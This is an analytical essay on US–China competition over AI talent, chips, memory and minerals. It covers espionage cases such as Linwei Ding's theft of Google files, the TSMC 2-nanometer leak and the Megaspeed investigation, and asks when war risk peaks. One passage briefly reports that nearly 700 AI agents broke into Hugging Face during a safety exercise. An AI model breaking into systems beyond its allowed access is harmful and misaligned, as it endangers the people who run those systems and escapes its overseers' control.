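Screening may still be worthwhile if the secrets are valuable enough. Suppose a laboratory has 100 foreign researchers, one of whom would steal from it. Strict screening has a 60 percent chance of stopping the thief but leads five honest researchers to quit, two of whom join a rival. If all researchers are equally valuable, the laboratory's lead over that rival shrinks by seven researchers, because it loses five and the rival gains two. Screening is then worthwhile only if the theft would do more damage than losing about 12 researchers (7 ÷ 0.6). The files of a leading model could easily be worth that much, but most internal documents would not be.

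This suggests monitoring who copies valuable files rather than scrutinizing whom a company hires. Monitoring files drives away fewer honest people and can also catch thieves whose nationality would not have raised suspicion.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent US resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

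Ding was meanwhile looking for work in China. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of one start-up, then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

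A San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing AI trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts for lack of evidence on this point but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

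Timing was important to the ruling because Chhabria asked what Ding knew or intended while he was uploading the files. Ding applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads the judge considered. In his application, he promised to help bring China's computing power "on par with the international level".

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. This was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. But it was shorter than the 18 months another court gave Anthony Levandowski, who stole Google's self-driving-car secrets and later worked for Uber, an American competitor (*Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

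The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry responded by promising "necessary measures" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

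The courts have established that Ding stole the files and planned to use them in China, but not that he was working for the Chinese government. The files would have been of limited use without a fab that could make the chips they described.

### The leak of TSMC's 2-nanometer process

The TSMC case involved a company from a friendly country, Japan. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. From 2023 to 2025 he asked former colleagues for confidential details of the etching equipment that TSMC used in its 2-nanometer process. The information could help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and sell more of them to TSMC. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

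In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under Taiwan's National Security Act and other laws. Three other TSMC engineers received two, three and six years. A Tokyo Electron employee got a suspended sentence, and the subsidiary was the first company convicted under the act's rules on core technologies. The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million) but suspended the fine on condition that it pay the same total to TSMC and the treasury. In July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

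AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that the court found Chen had acted to improve his own job performance. His sentence was still about ten times as long as Ding's, although Ding's plans involved a strategic rival of the United States. Courthouse News attributes the heavy sentences to Taiwan's determination to protect an industry its economy depends on.

Checks aimed at Chinese citizens would probably have missed this leak, which involved Taiwanese engineers and a trusted Japanese supplier. The case has remained mainly a criminal matter. Taiwan and Japan need each other's chip industries, and neither government had much to gain from turning it into a diplomatic dispute.

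### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, began as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In 2024 it committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed was suspected of sending restricted chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them from abroad.

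American officials opened an inquiry in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

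The case raised espionage concerns because Alice Huang had reportedly also had a romantic relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. American authorities reportedly suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board appointed independent directors to investigate whether he had shared corporate or national security information with her, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him*.

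| Allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | US criminal investigation open, no charges announced. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. |
| Alice Huang made false statements about buying servers | Singapore's police found too little evidence. They gave her a stern warning for deliberately playing down her role in the company. |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | The Justice Department had reached no conclusion by November. China denies it. |
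| Jensen Huang gave her confidential information | He denies it, and the board's inquiry continues. |

HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports the Singaporean findings, and Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports the Justice Department's position. Singapore has barred Alice Huang from entry while it continues to investigate Megaspeed and six other people.

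Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and five days later Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him on November 23, after pressure from President Trump and information from senior officials that it took to mean he posed no security risk. Trump said the government had no evidence of "any unlawful conduct" by Huang, according to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia board reinstates Huang as president and CEO as probe continues*.

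This statement counts in Huang's favor, but less than the result of a full investigation would. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "looking into" the matter did not mean there had been an investigation of Huang or Nvidia, and he avoided questions about how the department had reached its view, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. The lack of evidence of a crime also doesn't rule out that a foreign service tried to gain access to Huang, possibly without his knowledge.

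At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, but also that it might have been smuggling them in 2025, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the government had never warned him in a briefing about Alice Huang. House members said Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted him in a closed session, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), but the public has not seen that testimony.

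The case would show a weakness in export controls even if every allegation proved false. The controls depend partly on Nvidia to notice suspicious buyers, and Nvidia profits from selling to those buyers. The company has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

### Why states recruit and steal instead of fighting

Recruiting researchers costs far less than fighting for them. A government would spend $20 billion if it paid $100 million each to 200 leading researchers, roughly enough to staff another DeepSeek. China's official military budget for 2025 was about $250 billion. Researchers also work better when they are willing, so a captured laboratory would lose much of its value even if none of its staff escaped.

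States have taken scientists by force after winning wars, but they fought those wars for other reasons. In October 1946, Soviet troops moved more than 2,000 German specialists, many of them rocket and aircraft experts, to the Soviet Union in a single operation. The specialists helped Soviet engineers copy German designs, but Moscow kept the rocket experts away from its most important projects and sent most of them home in the 1950s.

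Stealing documents costs even less than recruiting researchers, and the owner may not notice for years. The thief gains directly and loses almost nothing unless someone catches the spy. A limited attack, by contrast, makes sense only if the attacker values the harm to its rival more than what it loses by attacking. Theft should therefore be much more common than sabotage or war.

Punishment is also usually mild. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a 20-year sentence in 2022 for trying to steal American aircraft-engine secrets, but went home in a prisoner exchange two years later. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Chinese steel group Pangang. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that criminal courts are often the hardest place to get a result, and that governments can use trade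 measures instead. The sanctions in the Ding case are an example.

Disputes over stolen technology have sometimes gone further than trials and sanctions, but none seems to have started a war. In 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, which it accused of helping to steal research, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu. Soviet spies obtained American atomic bomb designs in the 1940s, probably bringing forward the first Soviet test by a year or more, yet the United States did not attack. Theft can also lead to talks. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial gain, although American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

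But states have used force to deny a rival its scientists. Israel opened its air campaign against Iran in June 2025 partly by killing nuclear scientists, after years of assassinations widely attributed to it. Israel wanted to stop a weapons program and was ready to go to war over it. AI researchers are less suitable targets because there are thousands of them, they publish many of their methods, and the two countries with the most are nuclear powers. The danger would increase if a government believed a handful of people were about to give its rival a decisive weapon.

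### If AI does more of the research

Researchers may become less scarce if AI can do their work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

The estimate has serious limits. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable, and its experience may not apply elsewhere.

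The figure is limited evidence about the demand for researchers. Even if the 26 percent of work that AI leads took no human time, the same staff could do only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. If AI led 90 percent, they could do ten times as much. Until AI can do nearly everything, it makes the people who choose the research questions and check the results more productive, so companies may compete even harder for them.

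Top researchers seem likely to stay scarce for at least several more years, while junior ones become easier to replace because their tasks are easier to hand over. A simple S-shaped growth curve through Anthropic's two figures would reach about 92 percent by February 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining work may be harder to automate.

Automating research would also make theft more rewarding. A spy who steals chip designs still needs engineers who understand them, whereas a stolen model that can do research would supply much of that expertise. The thief would need many chips to run many copies of the model, so computing power would replace researchers as the scarce resource. Companies that now worry about losing staff would have more reason to guard the files of their trained models.

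### The four questions for researchers and secrets

Force is a poor way to acquire researchers who can still do useful work, but spies can copy documents and model files without damaging them. This is the main reason competition for talent differs so much from competition for oil.

The United States has relied on a steady supply of foreign researchers for decades, and its own visa policy now threatens that supply more than China does. China has less reason to worry about a shortage because it trains so many researchers itself, though it still tries to bring back experienced people from American laboratories.

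Training someone to replace a lost expert usually takes four to six years for a doctorate, followed by several more of practical experience. A company can shorten the wait by hiring from a competitor, which then has the shortage instead, or by giving more work to AI.

Both countries can retaliate without force. China can restrict its researchers' travel, and the United States can refuse visas or impose sanctions on companies that use stolen technology. Each measure also harms the country that uses it. A Chinese researcher in California has good reason to stay there if she expects to lose her passport on returning home, unless she also expects her American employer to treat her as a suspect.

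## Whether the risk peaks before abundance or later

Experienced AI researchers may stay scarce until AI can do most of their work, and the other inputs will become plentiful at different times. Abundance could arrive before some of these shortages end or long after all of them have ended. Writers on AI and war disagree about which years will be the most dangerous and whether scarce inputs cause the danger or limit it.

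### Four views on timing

One view is that the risk is highest while states are competing for inputs and have no share of the new wealth to lose. Drexler comes closest to this view because he treats the obstacles to cooperation as part of the transition. The political scientist Sarah Kreps also worries most about the years before the technology matures, but her concern is that states that know little about their rivals' progress can easily miscalculate. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous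 because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

The dependence view treats scarcity as the safer time, because breaking off relations would do both sides too much harm. Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to use its reliance on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. The analyst Einar Tangen says much the same about American reliance on Chinese minerals. "Washington is hostile, but it is hooked," he said in an Outlook India article.

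If dependence keeps the peace, the risk should rise as dependence ends. Few people explicitly defend this decoupling view for the US–China relationship as a whole, but it is a familiar worry in Taiwan, where some people expect America to lose interest once it can make its own chips. Copeland's theory of trade expectations only partly supports the view, because a state that has built its own supply has less reason to fear being cut off.

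Others expect the greatest danger when one state nears a decisive lead in AI, regardless of who controls the chips, energy and talent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated this view early, in a 2024 essay. He wrote that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites this line in its account of the view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's premise, so they propose deterring a bid for dominance with threats of sabotage.

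### Would a state attack to stop a decisive lead?

Powell's model of preventive war gives some support to the decisive-lead view. In the model, a declining state has reason to attack only if the shift in power is large and abrupt. A shortage of chips or minerals weakens a country over years, which leaves time to bargain. A sudden leap in AI might cause a large enough shift within months.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons for and against expecting China or the United States to attack the other over superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might risk it rather than let its rival gain a decisive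 advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was improving explosively.

Fearon, also in the RAND collection, doubts that the advantage would be decisive. A nuclear state can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike in advance. So even a country far behind in AI could still deter an invasion. His argument seems strong, but it is a reason for restraint only if leaders accept it. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack.

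According to RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The risk would then peak after one country has AGI and before a second gets it. One plausible reason is that the leader would by then know what AGI can do, while a country trying to prevent the monopoly could only guess. Hsiao reports a common belief that the American lead is only months, so this period could be short.

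Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether people who advise governments should explain how powerful AI may become, which could make preventive war more tempting, or mostly say nothing and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Keeping quiet seems worse, because leaders who learned of a rival's breakthrough during a crisis would have no time to prepare a response. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing may not feel threatened until late in the race.

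The leading state could also try to look less threatening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways for the United States to do this, such as writing a commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for its AI models. The United States would have to let others check that it had kept this commitment, which might expose secrets it wants to protect.

### When each shortage might ease

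In one of the few forecasts with a firm date, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030 and sees little risk of oversupply (金融界, *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). In October 2026 the company said it had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Buyers without such agreements will have to compete for the rest.

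The shortage extends beyond AI because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have moved production to high-bandwidth memory, leaving less ordinary memory for phones and computers. In March Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said the industry's supply of silicon wafers was more than 20 percent below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). New plants from Samsung and Micron should begin to ease the shortage in 2028.

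Chey and Kwak have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts at high prices. Their forecast is also sensitive to demand. Supply has to grow only about 5 percent a year faster than demand to close a 20 percent gap in five years. If supply grew 25 percent a year and demand growth fell to 10 percent, the gap would close in less than two years. SK Hynix's shares in October were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Memory makers know that booms can end quickly, and SK Hynix itself lost 7.7 trillion won on its operations in 2023.

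A slump in AI spending would ease the shortage without bringing abundance. It might still reduce the risk of conflict, since chips would look less valuable and a decisive lead less likely.

The dates in the table for inputs other than memory come from estimates discussed earlier, and several are rough.

| Input | Who is short of it or exposed | When this might ease |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium | The United States and its allies | 2028 to 2030 |
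| Advanced packaging outside Taiwan | The United States | Partly from 2028 |
| Grid connections | Mostly American developers | 2029 to 2035, depending on the site |
| Memory chips | Buyers everywhere | End of 2030 |
| Leading-edge chips | China | Early 2030s |
| Leading-edge chips if Taiwan's plants stopped | The United States | Well after 2030 |
| Battery graphite | Most countries other than China | After 2030 |
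| Rare-earth magnets | Most countries other than China | After 2035 |

Shortages that affect buyers generally, such as the shortage of memory, could ease around 2030, while some countries' dependence on a rival would last considerably longer. China and the United States would also stop depending on each other at different times. China might be making its own leading-edge chips in 2033 while American manufacturers still needed Chinese magnets. For a few years, China could then withstand a break in trade that the United States could not.

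### How soon abundance might arrive

Forecasts of AI are spread much more widely than these dates. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave AI a 10 percent chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Rendall and colleagues note that the estimated dates have since moved earlier, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

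Abundance would come later than AGI because, as skeptics of very fast growth point out, new ideas still have to be bought, produced and adopted. More than half of the survey's participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If abundance comes about five years after AGI, it would arrive around 2032 with AGI in 2027, or around 2052 with AGI in 2047.

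### Which order of events supports which view?

These dates are illustrative, and the table is based on the assumption that China and the United States could each do without the other's inputs by about 2037.

| Order of events | Example | Views it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance arrives before dependence ends | Abundance in 2032 | Scarcity or dependence |
| Dependence ends long before abundance | Abundance in 2052 | Decoupling |
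| A decisive lead appears during the shortages | Lead in 2029 | Scarcity or decisive lead |
| A decisive lead appears after the shortages | Lead in 2040 | Decisive lead |

The scarcity and dependence views concern the same years, so dates alone can't settle the dispute between them. They disagree about whether dependence makes a government more cautious or more desperate. The truce over minerals and chips suggests that it has made both governments somewhat more cautious so far. Dependence made Japan more desperate in 1941, but Japan had already lost its supply and had almost nothing to withhold in return.

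The decoupling view holds only if AI progress is slow. If abundance arrived in 2052, China and the United States could spend fifteen years without mutual dependence or a shared boom to restrain them. They would not necessarily fight, because a country with its own chips and magnets would also have less reason to seize anyone else's. The danger would come from disputes over territory and status that trade had helped to contain, most obviously the dispute over Taiwan.

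If AI progress is fast, the risk peaks in the same few years under both the scarcity and decisive-lead views, and scarce chips would help decide which country gets the lead. Hsiao expects something like this, since she doubts that Taiwanese investment in American chip plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. President Trump is more hopeful about the plants and has said the United States will have half of the chipmaking business by 2029.

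Most of the total risk of war may come after the years when the annual risk is highest. Suppose the chance of a major war is 2 percent a year during four years of acute scarcity and 0.5 percent a year during the next twenty. The risk adds up to about 8 percent over the first four years and 9.5 percent over the next twenty, so a government that prepared only for the years of scarcity would be unprepared for more than half of the total risk.

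A war could also start elsewhere, at a time unrelated to the supply of AI's inputs. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how large powers can end up on opposite sides of a regional war, and how AI could spread disinformation that makes crisis talks harder and leave those powers less time to decide. The war in Iran began while memory chips were scarce, but it is hardly evidence for the scarcity view.

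Because the forecasts differ by decades, policies that work under several possible sequences of events have an advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race, partly by making its AI industry more resilient.

If AI advances abruptly, the risk seems most likely to peak around the time one side gains a decisive lead, and scarce chips would intensify the competition for that lead. If AI advances slowly, there may be no clear peak, and the end of mutual dependence in the 2030s would deserve more attention than today's shortages.

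### Is there really no shared gain yet?

States already have a shared gain to protect in trade, although the scarcity view assumes they have none until abundance arrives. The estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent gives some idea of the size of that gain. On the logarithmic scale used for Drexler's example, this cut is a loss of about 0.12, or roughly a sixtieth of the 6.9 that a thousandfold expansion would bring.

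So today's gain is small compared with the promised one, and also smaller than the 0.59 from taking 90 percent of two states' combined wealth. But a real seizure would capture far less than that, and captured chip plants would probably stop working. A modest gain can restrain a government if its alternative is worse.

New cooperation between Washington and Beijing has added less. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they agreed to a $30 billion reciprocal tariff-reduction arrangement in September 2026. If this lowered tariffs by 20 percentage points on $30 billion of goods in each direction, importers in each country would save $6 billion a year. Average tariffs are still high, at 36.5 percent on Chinese goods and 31 percent on American ones. The trade truce first lasted a year and was then extended by only two months. Philippe Le Corre, a professor at ESSEC Business School, told Al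 Jazeera that the extensions were "getting shorter and shorter". The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao called the latest one a "useful interim step".

#### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

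Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named several topics for the US-China AI dialogue, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

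An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent an AI accident from starting a war. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Until they do, the channel will depend on what each government happens to know and chooses to disclose.

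The dialogue is good evidence that rivals can already gain from cooperating on AI, because an accident could hurt both, but much weaker evidence that they will share the wealth. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at their November 19 meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but he added that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Sun had suggested in May that keeping chips out of the talks might improve the atmosphere. That may well be right, but it leaves the dispute over inputs unresolved.

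### Would new scarcities replace the old ones?

Some writers doubt that scarcity will ever end. *The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming article by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, says in its subtitle that AI cannot end scarcity. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) predicts that energy and customers' attention will become the scarce resources. The Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, uses AI companies as an example of continuing scarcity, because a computer training a new model can't also serve customers or run safety tests, and each gain in efficiency encourages a company to attempt something larger.

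The supply chain's main bottleneck has already moved from packaging to memory and may move next to leading-edge fabs. Leading-edge chips also stay scarce by definition, since the term refers to the newest process in use. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China after newer models overtake them, perhaps in two or three years (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China would then have far more computing power than it has now but would still lack access to the best chips.

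The more worrying new scarcities are of things that one country can hold and another can take or destroy, such as energy sites, useful orbits and, eventually, resources in space. Growth also can't increase the supply of what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, whose value lies in having more than others, such as military superiority and first place in AI. Some other scarcities don't give states a reason to fight, because nobody can blockade customers' attention and companies can usually settle a shortage of engineers or office space by paying more.

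The scarcity period may therefore have no clear end, if an end means that every state has all the inputs it wants. It is more useful to ask how much a state would lose if a rival cut off its supply. In the earlier example, a war to seize an input was worth 50 units, so a state that could keep more than 50 of its 100 units without the input had no reason to fight for it. So shortages can continue indefinitely without making seizure worthwhile, as long as stockpiles, substitutes and other suppliers keep the loss from a cut-off small enough. Governments can start securing these now, regardless of when abundance arrives.
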